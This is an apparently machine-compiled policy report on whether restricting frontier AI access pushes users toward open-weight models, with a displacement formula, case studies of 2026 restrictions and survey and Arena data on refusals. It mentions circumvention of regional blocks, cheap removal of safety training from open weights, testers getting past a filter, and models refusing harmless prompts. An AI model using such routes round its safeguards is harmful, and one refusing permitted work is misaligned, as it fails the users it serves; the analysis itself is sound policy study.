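# Whether restricting frontier AI access drives users toward less-safeguarded open models

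## Forms of restriction and the alternatives open to users

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks. A model may refuse a request, its developer may require proof of identity before lifting certain limits, and some models are available only to a few dozen chosen customers. Governments have also begun to set limits. In this report, a restriction means any step a developer or government takes to limit what a hosted model will do, who may use it, or when it is released.

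Developers mostly justify restrictions as protection against misuse, above all help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The word safeguards covers trained refusals, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, user vetting, monitoring and account bans.

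Critics respond that blocked users can turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many such models exist, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a varied set of Chinese ones that developers around the world already use widely. Displacement occurs when a blocked user moves to another model or service for the same purpose. If a restriction mainly displaces people to models with weaker safeguards and no monitoring, it may achieve little and could even do harm. The strength of this objection depends first on the kind of restriction and the user's alternatives.

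### How developers and governments restrict access

The most common restrictions apply to individual requests. Developers train a model to decline certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic reported that, by its own early count, this affected under 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that it had tuned the filters cautiously enough to catch harmless requests too. For the time being, most biology and chemistry questions went to the weaker model.

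OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes safeguards that can review a user's account as well as individual requests. Classifiers read an answer while the model is still producing it. If they detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and it withholds the answer if that model finds a violation. Flagged activity can also trigger a review of the account across many conversations, because a single exchange about a software flaw looks much the same whether the user is a defender or an attacker. OpenAI expected the system to delay some legitimate work for the same reason.

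The usual remedy for those mistakes is verified access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals. OpenAI opened such a scheme for security work in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and by late November it had grown into Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which suits tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches. Only businesses and other organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which is for advanced security assessments. Approval is not automatic, and approved users may not resell or pass on what they get. OpenAI also withdraws approval from individuals who give up the required hardware key (a physical device for logging in).

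Vetting may not help professionals who are wrongly blocked, because the benefit depends on their tier. According to OpenAI's table for applicants, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but face the same safeguards as everyone else on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red lowers them. An independent researcher can therefore pass the vetting and still meet standard refusals on the strongest model.

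A still narrower form of access is release to a few partners. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic launched it only for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic then announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 5 November, OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. Customers who already had Daybreak Red needed separate approval at first, though OpenAI promised to extend the model to all of them within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

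Sometimes a developer withholds a model from everyone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the stated reason was dissatisfaction with how well the older model stayed within what users had authorised, not fear of malicious users.

Blocks by country or nationality apply to users because of who they are, regardless of what they ask. Anthropic has long barred some regions, including China, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to firms more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in those regions, wherever the firms operate. A further update took effect on 12 November 2026. CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026), in the Russian trade press, reported that the update bars organisations registered in Russia or under Russian control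 from using the chatbot and programming tools, including through cloud platforms and resellers, and that Anthropic calls this a clarification of older rules. Territorial blocks also affect people they were not aimed at. Anthropic's list excludes five entire Ukrainian regions, so residents of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, cities under Ukrainian control, lost access along with people in the occupied areas, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*.

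The US government went further in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all its customers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) considered it unprecedented for a licence requirement to cover every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

Later that month, the government began approving individual customers. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first request of its kind before a launch. The government approved about 20 organisations one by one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. On the day of that preview, Anthropic received permission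 to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The legal status of these approvals was unclear. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the default. When the wider release came in July, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had never needed permission (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

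### Closed, hosted open and self-run models

A trained model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, so whether a restriction can bind a user depends on who holds the file.

The developer of a closed hosted model keeps the weights and lets people send requests to its own servers or to those of a contracted cloud company. All the restrictions just described depend on this arrangement, which also covers customers who use the model through another company's platform. Anthropic, for example, keeps records of all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from those customers.

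With a hosted open model, the weights are public, but the user still goes through a company's servers. That company may be the developer or an unrelated business that downloaded the weights. It can filter requests, keep logs and ban accounts, but the technology doesn't require it to, and hosts differ in what they do. If the host is another business, the developer has no control over its servers beyond what the licence provides.

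A self-run model operates on hardware the user owns or rents. No company screens the requests or answers, and the developer never learns that the conversation took place. The only remaining safeguards are those that training left in the model itself, which are its tendency to refuse some requests and any gaps in its knowledge.

| Safeguard | Closed hosted model | Hosted open model | Self-run model |
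|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present; the developer can strengthen them later | Present, unless the host offers an altered version | Present until someone removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run by the developer | Only if the host runs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Vetting, monitoring, bans | Available to the developer | Available to the host | None |
| Repair or withdrawal after release | Possible for all users at once | Possible on that host's servers only | Up to the user |

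Trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with a model once its weights are released, and researchers have repeatedly shown that people with access to the weights can undo safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews work that puts the cost at a few hundred dollars of computing or less. Safety tests on the original model are therefore a poor guide to how modified versions will behave. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too, but the developer can notice the attempt and cut off the customer.

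A company that hosts its model can limit or revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or retire the model. It loses these powers over any copy of the weights that someone downloads. The holder can duplicate the file, alter it, build it into other software and upload the result for others to do the same, and the developer receives no signal when any of this happens. Deleting the original download page does not affect existing copies, and a safer new version helps only the people who choose to switch. Toh and Jain therefore argue that developers should not release the weights of the most capable models, and should offer those models only through hosted services or controlled access agreements. They advocate tiered access, but the technical point does not depend on their proposal. They also grant that open weights bring real benefits, including private use on local machines, independent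 auditing and less reliance on a few companies.

Some Chinese models are also closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as unavailable for download. A user who leaves an American service for a Chinese one may therefore still depend on a company's servers and be subject to its filters and logs. But companies continue to release downloadable models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Baidu published the weights of a new low-cost model in the same week that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers.

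### What a blocked user can do

Someone who meets a restriction can get around it, rephrase the request, move to another closed service, move to a hosted open model, run a model themselves, wait, or give up.

The easiest option is to rephrase the request, and explaining the context may be enough if a harmless request tripped a filter. On Fable 5, the user might also accept the weaker model's answer or apply for verified access. The developer can see all of this, so someone who keeps rewording a harmful request leaves more evidence for an account-level review.

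Circumvention means getting around a restriction while still using the restricted service, for instance through a false location or someone else's account. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from barred countries had kept using Claude, some through subsidiaries abroad, which prompted its ownership rule. Developers have kept tightening restrictions since. CNews reported mass account closures in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that identity checks had uneven results, with some users losing their accounts after showing a Chinese passport while others kept theirs. OpenAI set 20 November as the start date for screening outside services that resell direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model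 Access* (2026). A person who circumvents a block may defeat the vetting but still gets the restricted model, with its refusals, filters and logging.

Moving to another closed service is displacement, but not necessarily toward weaker safeguards, because the rival may filter just as strictly. Users may also lose little by switching. Anthropic protested the June directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an interest in making that argument, but if it was right, blocking one company's model did little to keep those capabilities from users.

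The critics' argument concerns the next two options. Using a hosted open model is little harder than using any other online service. Running a model oneself takes suitable hardware and some skill, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Either way, the user usually gives up some capability, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

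Waiting deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many restrictions are short or loosen over time. The limit on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1, released in September, would step in 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests, also by Anthropic's figures. A user with harmful aims can also wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In that case the restriction has delayed the user, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it.

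Restrictions are meant to make malicious users give up, but it is a loss when a hospital's security team gives up, and no usage statistic will show it.

The options also depend on the type of restriction. A chemist whose question trips Fable's filter has all seven. A resident of Zaporizhzhia cannot get past a regional block by rewording a question or using a verification scheme for security professionals. Blocks on whole populations rule out the milder responses and leave only circumvention, switching providers or going without, so one would expect more displacement from them than from filters, at least among people with no harmful purpose.

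A user can also keep a subscription to Claude for most work and send only the refused requests elsewhere. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among models, told Axios in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards. His business gains when customers spread their requests among models, so his claim is weak evidence of how many do. But split use would barely show up in a count of lost subscribers, even though the requests that moved would be the ones the filters had caught.

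## The displacement argument and its break-even point

Critics of restrictions look at the options open to a blocked user and draw a conclusion about harm. Their argument has five steps:

1. A restriction blocks real demand, and the people it stops still want what they asked for.
2. Substitutes exist that can supply it.
3. Blocked users move to those substitutes.
4. They do as much harm there as before, or more, because the safeguards are weaker and nobody is monitoring.
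5. The restriction therefore gains nothing, or backfires.

The first four steps are factual claims, and each can be true to a greater or lesser degree. Half of the blocked users might move, or nearly all of them, and the substitute might be almost as useful to a criminal or much less useful. Displacement may reduce the benefit of a restriction without eliminating it, cancel the benefit, or leave more harm than there would have been with no restriction. It is easy to go from the first of these conclusions to the last because "they'll just use something else" sounds like support for all three.

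### The formula and three cases

Two quantities decide which conclusion holds. The displacement rate, d, is the share of blocked users, or of blocked use, that moves to a substitute. The harm ratio, r, is the harm expected from a displaced user on the substitute, divided by the harm expected from the same user had the restriction not existed. Suppose a restriction stops an amount of harm B at its source. A share d of that harm moves elsewhere and shrinks or grows by the factor r on the way, so an amount B × d × r comes back:

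Net reduction in harm = B(1 − d r)

The break-even point is where d times r equals 1. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not estimate any real restriction.

| Case | d | r | Share of harm that returns | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the blocked users move to a weaker substitute | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 70% of the benefit survives |
| All of them move to a weaker substitute | 1 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% of the benefit survives |
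| Most of them move, and do more harm there | 0.7 | 1.5 | 105% | The restriction backfires, adding harm equal to 5% of B |

If the substitute is worse for the purpose, the restriction keeps 40% of its benefit even when every blocked user moves. Since d cannot exceed 1, a restriction can backfire only if r is above 1. That threshold rises as fewer users move, to 2 if half of them move and 5 if a fifth do.

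B includes only the harm the restriction stops, so circumvention reduces B but does not affect d. If 100 units of harm are possible and a fifth gets past the filter, B is 80, and the net reduction in the table's first case is 56.

Counting all users equally can also give the wrong d. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 people, of whom 10 intend harm, and 9 of those 10 move to another model but only 99 of the 990 harmless users do. Displacement is about 11% across all users but 90% among those who intend harm. With r at 0.6, 54% of the harm returns, while the overall rate would imply 6.5%. The same method can overstate d if many harmless users leave because the filter blocked them by mistake, since usage statistics will show a large d even though hardly any harm returns.

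Averages cause a similar problem when different groups face different substitutes. Suppose novices and experts each account for half of B. Novices rarely move and get little from the substitute (d = 0.2, r = 0.3), while experts usually move and get full value from it (d = 0.9, r = 1). Then 48% of the harm returns. Multiplying the average d by the average r gives only 36%, because the people most likely to move also get the most from the substitute. The formula is therefore safest when applied to one group at a time.

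### What moves the harm ratio

A capability gap lowers r because a weaker model is less help to someone planning an attack, but losing the developer's monitoring raises r. Toh and Jain model both effects, with expected risk depending on a system's capability and on a "control strength" that falls as access broadens.

A little algebra shows how the two combine. Let c be the damage a user could do with the substitute, as a fraction of what the restricted model would have allowed. Let q be the share of that damage that the developer's monitoring would have prevented if the restriction had not driven the user away. If nobody monitors the substitute, then

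r = c / (1 − q)

Both values of r in the table come from the same substitute, with c at 0.6. The ratio r is 0.6 if there was no effective monitoring to lose, and 1.5 if monitoring would have prevented 60% of the damage. It exceeds 1 when monitoring would have prevented more than 40% of the damage.

That condition is hard to meet in some fields. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) doubted that even developers of closed models could reliably identify misuse in cybersecurity, since looking for software flaws is often legitimate work. Account-level reviews like those OpenAI now runs are meant to address this problem, and they raise q if they succeed. Better monitoring thus increases the protection lost when a refusal drives users away.

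q also depends on which restriction the critic is criticizing. If a service refuses a suspicious question that it could have answered and logged, it may push the user away from monitoring that would otherwise have continued, and q could be large. But critics often attack the whole package of refusals, filters, vetting and logs. Without any of these, the hosted model would be as unmonitored as a self-run one. In that comparison, q is zero, r equals c, and the restriction backfires only if the substitute is the more capable tool. The backfire claim is therefore much more plausible against a single refusal than against safeguards as a whole.

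The user's destination also matters. A user who leaves one closed service for another with similar monitoring is still subject to similar oversight, so r again depends only on capability. For a narrow task, c can exceed 1 when users can adapt an open-weight model to it, as people have done with image generators.

### Carbon leakage

Climate policy has the same problem. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some production moves to countries that do not, and emissions there rise. Economists call this carbon leakage, and the leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. A rate of 30% means that increases abroad offset 30% of the cut at home, and a rate above 100% means that the tax increased the world's emissions. The leakage rate corresponds to d times r. If a steel mill closes under the tax and its production moves to a dirtier furnace abroad, r is above 1.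 If nobody replaces the production, d is zero.

Displacement is harder to assess for AI than for carbon emissions. Governments keep accounts of emissions, but nobody keeps them for AI misuse. The damage from misuse also depends heavily on who is doing it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

One remedy for carbon leakage is a border charge on imports from countries without a carbon tax. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a penalty on the substitutes, and the US government has considered one. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, relaying New York Times reporting, describes talks among senior officials about sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The administration backed off for the time being after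 the technology industry objected. A border charge works because steel has to pass through a port. A ban could make a model harder to use by stopping American cloud companies from hosting it, but it would do little about copies that people already have.

### Legitimate users and the long run

The formula counts only misuse. Restrictions also harm people with honest purposes, and when this loss, L, is included, a restriction can do more harm than good well before d times r reaches the break-even point of 1. If B and L could be measured on one scale, a restriction with B at 100 and L at 80 would have a net benefit of 20. If 30% of the harm then returned through displacement, the benefit would fall to 70, which is less than L.

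Substitutes also reduce L. A chemist who turns to an open model after a refusal loses some time and perhaps gets a worse answer. Good alternatives therefore weaken both the case that a restriction prevents harm and the complaint that it hurts honest users.

In cybersecurity, the harms and benefits of restricting access are hard to separate, because blocking defenders can lead to more successful attacks. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turned to a Chinese open-weight model while investigating a break-in, after commercial models refused to process the attack data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the case for giving defenders frontier access is stronger because attackers can use open-weight models without limits. It also reports a joint statement by companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Mistral that defenders need models comparable to those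 of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Several of the signatories publish open models or sell the chips that run them. Their point about defenders is still sound, but verified access to frontier models would meet that need as well as open models do.

Over a longer period, displacement could change which developers lead. If restrictions send customers and revenue to developers with weaker safeguards, those developers can improve their models faster. The substitutes then become more capable and r rises, even for restrictions that worked well at first.

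The most prominent advocate of this argument is David Sacks, an AI investor and former White House "AI czar" who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On 17 July 2026, a day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, he warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America bogged itself down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He opposed, among other things, the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Two days later he criticized the developers' own limits, writing that he saw no reason to hold American models back on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" and that doing so only made the country less competitive.

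Sacks's example was a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) points out that this is one user's account, not a benchmark. If true, it shows that the refusals hindered a legitimate user and lost a sale, but it is not evidence of whether malicious users do more harm after they switch models.

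Sacks's claim is nevertheless more careful than the general argument, since he limits it to tasks the Chinese models do equally well. For those tasks c is 1, so r is at least 1 and the restriction keeps at most B(1 − d), the harm it prevents among people who don't move. His conclusion follows if nearly everyone moves, which is believable for programmers who already use several services but less obvious for other people.

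The link from refusals to lost leadership is weaker still, because customers have other reasons to leave. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) stresses that Kimi K3 cost 40% less and that companies could customise it or run it themselves, which would put pressure on American prices even if no American model refused anything. Fable 5's filters also affected only a small share of sessions, so they would have to annoy customers out of proportion to that share to reduce revenue much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that excessive American regulation is the reason. How users switch also matters, because developers of open models generally don't receive the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Someone who downloads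 a Chinese model and runs it privately therefore helps its developer less than a paying customer of its hosted service would.

Commercial interests shape the positions on both sides. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry".

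### Restriction without governed alternatives

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a more cautious version of the argument. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses on countries that cannot train or host frontier models themselves. He argues that restricting access "without governed alternatives" may move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. He expects unapproved use through informal channels, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift of demand to providers outside Western regulation. Each would move activity away from places where someone could at least partly audit it.

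Gomes compares three policies. Under restriction alone, demand moves to unmonitored systems, offshore providers and smugglers. If governments combine restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, more users stay where auditing is possible. He prefers the third policy, which allows wide distribution of model weights and puts the checks into the chips that run them.

His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools, and an American prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade bans, but they don't measure d, the share of blocked users who do so. They also involve an employer's ban and an export control on chips, which differ from a model's refusal.

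The paper is mostly about limits on open weights and chips, and some of its reasoning doesn't apply to hosted models. Gomes compares open-weight models with encryption software, whose export the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s. That effort failed because anyone could copy the code. But users of a closed model never hold its weights, so copying affects a restriction on hosted access only by making open substitutes available.

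He also concedes that access limits can reduce real risks, especially where capabilities are extreme, though displacement may offset the gain. He further concedes that people who specifically want to evade oversight will still leave, even if monitored alternatives are available. This second concession narrows his remedy, because monitored alternatives lower d among users who would accept monitoring. They mainly reduce the burden on legitimate users and do much less about the small group that accounts for most of B.

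### Friction and delay

Supporters of restrictions can accept that substitutes exist and still expect less harm. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that tiered access "raises the price and lowers the frequency" of proliferation at the frontier. Gomes defends his chip controls with similar reasoning, arguing that door locks are necessary even though they don't prevent all burglaries. His point applies equally to refusals. Each extra step toward a substitute takes money, skill or persistence, and people who run out of any of these before they reach it keep d below 1. How many do so is an empirical question, and the share probably differs greatly between impulsive users and professional criminals.

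Delay works differently, because r changes over time. Suppose an open-weight model that matches a restricted one arrives after eight months, and that 80% of blocked users move throughout. r is 0.3 before the model arrives and 1.2 afterwards, because the new model is as good and nobody monitors it. In the first eight months 24% of the harm returns, and from then on 96% does. If attempts are spread evenly, 48% returns over the first year. The restriction therefore prevents about half of that year's harm, but almost none once the new model arrives. These numbers are illustrative too, and they assume that attackers don't simply wait for the better model. If they do, the restriction only postpones their attacks.

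Even a delay helps if defenders use it. If a company patches a software flaw in the meantime, the next open model can't find it. Sacks made a similar case in May, two months before he complained about American limits. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he expected Chinese models to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, and urged Americans to scan their code and patch it before then. If six months of warning is that useful, keeping the strongest models from attackers for six months is useful too. The two positions are compatible if defenders can use the models during the lead, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI say their partner programmes are for.

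### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues had already asked a version of the displacement question about open models when they examined the marginal risk of an open release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. In their six-step framework, an analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six.

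The framework's designers allow the baseline to be a closed model behind a company's interface, but they warn against assuming that such a model is safe, since its safeguards also fail. A critic of refusals makes the same comparison in reverse, asking how much harm a refusal removes when open models are already available. The framework has no place for L because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and leaves out the cost of not releasing a model, omissions its designers acknowledge.

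This kind of comparison can mislead when several developers make it separately. Suppose there are three closed services of equal ability and one weaker open model. If one service starts refusing a type of request, 90% of the users it blocks might go to its rivals, with r at 1, and only 10% of the benefit would survive. If all three refuse, only the open model is left as a substitute. Half the blocked users might move to it, with r at 0.6, and 70% of the benefit would survive. A refusal that achieves little when one company adopts it can therefore achieve much more as an industry rule. But each company can correctly conclude that refusing on its own achieves little, and if all of them act on that, none will refuse.

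The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 followed tests in which Amazon found ways past the model's filter. That month Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at an AI security startup, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that he had seen no evidence of Amazon getting anything from Fable that it could not have got from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus models or Chinese models. He said GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would do such work without a filter in the way. If he was right, suspending Fable alone prevented very little harm, though his argument leaves open what a filter on every closed model would achieve. He did not extend the argument to the more restricted Mythos 5, which he called almost certainly the best model for finding bugs and singled out for its skill at writing working exploits. By that assessment, an attacker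 without access to Mythos would have had to use a weaker model.

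## How ordinary users respond to refusals and content rules

The third step of the critics' argument is that blocked users move to substitutes. This is easiest to test on people with no harmful aim, because they far outnumber criminals and they answer surveys. Models sometimes refuse them when they write fiction, ask about medicines or want help with a video game. The number who move is weak evidence about malicious users, but it affects how much a restriction burdens honest people.

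### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations in which the visitor wrote only one message. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model on them to sort all the answers into five groups. In an ethical refusal, the model declines on grounds of safety, law or propriety. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks something it needs, such as live price data. Each kind of refusal has a milder form, the disclaimer, in which the model states its reservation but still attempts the task. All other answers count as normal. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers Pasch held back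 for testing.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals did worst, winning only 4% of contests against a normal answer, compared with 13% for technical refusals. After Pasch controlled for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21. Visitors seem to dislike a refusal more when the model is unwilling to help than when it is unable to.

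The penalty shrank when the prompt was plainly objectionable. Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of contests and lost 43%, while refusals of other prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Most visitors still did not prefer the refusal when the prompt was flagged, though 45% called a tie, in some cases presumably because both models had refused.

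The wording of a refusal also mattered. Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Disclaimers lowered win rates far less than refusals did, and ethical disclaimers still won 27% of contests against normal answers. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, though models rarely did this on their own. The user's actual reason for wanting the information made almost no difference.

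In Pasch's data, 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A developer could drop many of these refusals, and so irritate users less, while keeping the ones that guard against serious misuse. The tool reflects only one company's idea of what is sensitive and can miss things, so the 70% figure does not measure how often refusals were mistaken.

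Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to study how refusals affect the market. They estimated a discrete-choice model, a statistical method that infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. In their model, users choose whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and which model gives the best response when some may refuse. Closed models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they also refused more, which let open-weight models compete for risky prompts despite their lower quality. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that differences in moderation policy make the market less concentrated, and that imposing the same policy on every model could strengthen the closed developers.

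This is the best statistical support so far for the critics' mechanism, but it also limits what they can conclude. In this account, open models win risky prompts because stronger models refuse them, so a malicious user who switches gets a worse answer, which lowers r. The open models' advantage also depends on the rules differing between models. If all hosted models followed the same rule, some risky demand would move to self-run models and some would disappear, but the proportions cannot be determined from votes on a website.

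### Why a vote is not a departure

Voting against a refusal in Arena is much easier than leaving a service, because the alternative is already on the screen and the visitor loses nothing by choosing it. A ChatGPT subscriber who meets a refusal has to think of another service, open an account, perhaps pay for it, and do without saved conversations. The subscriber will also consider what ChatGPT does well. About one answer in 38 in Pasch's data was an ethical refusal, and plenty of people will put up with that to get the other 37.

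The votes also don't show what people do next. Pasch dropped longer conversations so that each vote would reflect only the first answer. This is sensible for measuring annoyance, but it removes cases in which someone rephrased the request and got help. Arena visitors are also self-selected, and people who compare chatbots out of interest are probably more willing to switch than most users.

A vote more closely resembles the smaller decision of whether to send a single request to another assistant, which takes a few seconds for someone who has two open. Pasch's 4% figure suggests that when one assistant refuses and the other answers, such a person would nearly always prefer the one that answers.

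Content restrictions may not drive ordinary users toward less-safeguarded open models. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected more than 3,000 Wikipedia passages on 421 social topics and every two weeks told GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model to repeat them. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems they tested. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, so OpenAI users could get fewer refusals by switching to the newer model. DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, but the version it hosts often refused on subjects that are sensitive in China, where OpenAI's models did not, so people researching those subjects would get more refusals by switching to it. These rates come from encyclopedia text and don't show how often fiction writers or people with medical questions are refused, but they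 suggest that refusals are rare in most everyday use.

### What people choose an assistant for

Surveys give more direct evidence of switching. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, weighted to match the country's AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Nearly 10% had used DeepSeek in the past month, but only 0.6% used it as their main assistant. For Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, the figures were 20% and 1.8%. If content rules had been driving many American consumers away from the leading assistants, more people would have named DeepSeek or Grok as their main assistant. The survey compared eight general assistants, so it would not have picked up people who had moved to companion apps or self-run models.

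Zou also ran an experiment on what drives the choice. Six times, each respondent picked one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, in whether human reviewers read conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored material. Respondents named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices and human review for 29%. Refusals and content rules were not among the features, so the results don't show how they compare with price.

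Zou's respondents valued a guarantee against human review at $11.20 a month, more than any other feature. The figure rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Self-run models offer that privacy, so some honest people may have a reason to switch to them even if no model ever refused their requests. However, these valuations are based on hypothetical plans. Only 18% of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

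Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. That 43% could most easily send a refused request elsewhere. Enthusiasts spread their use more widely. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited 388 respondents in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Of those who gave full details, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months.

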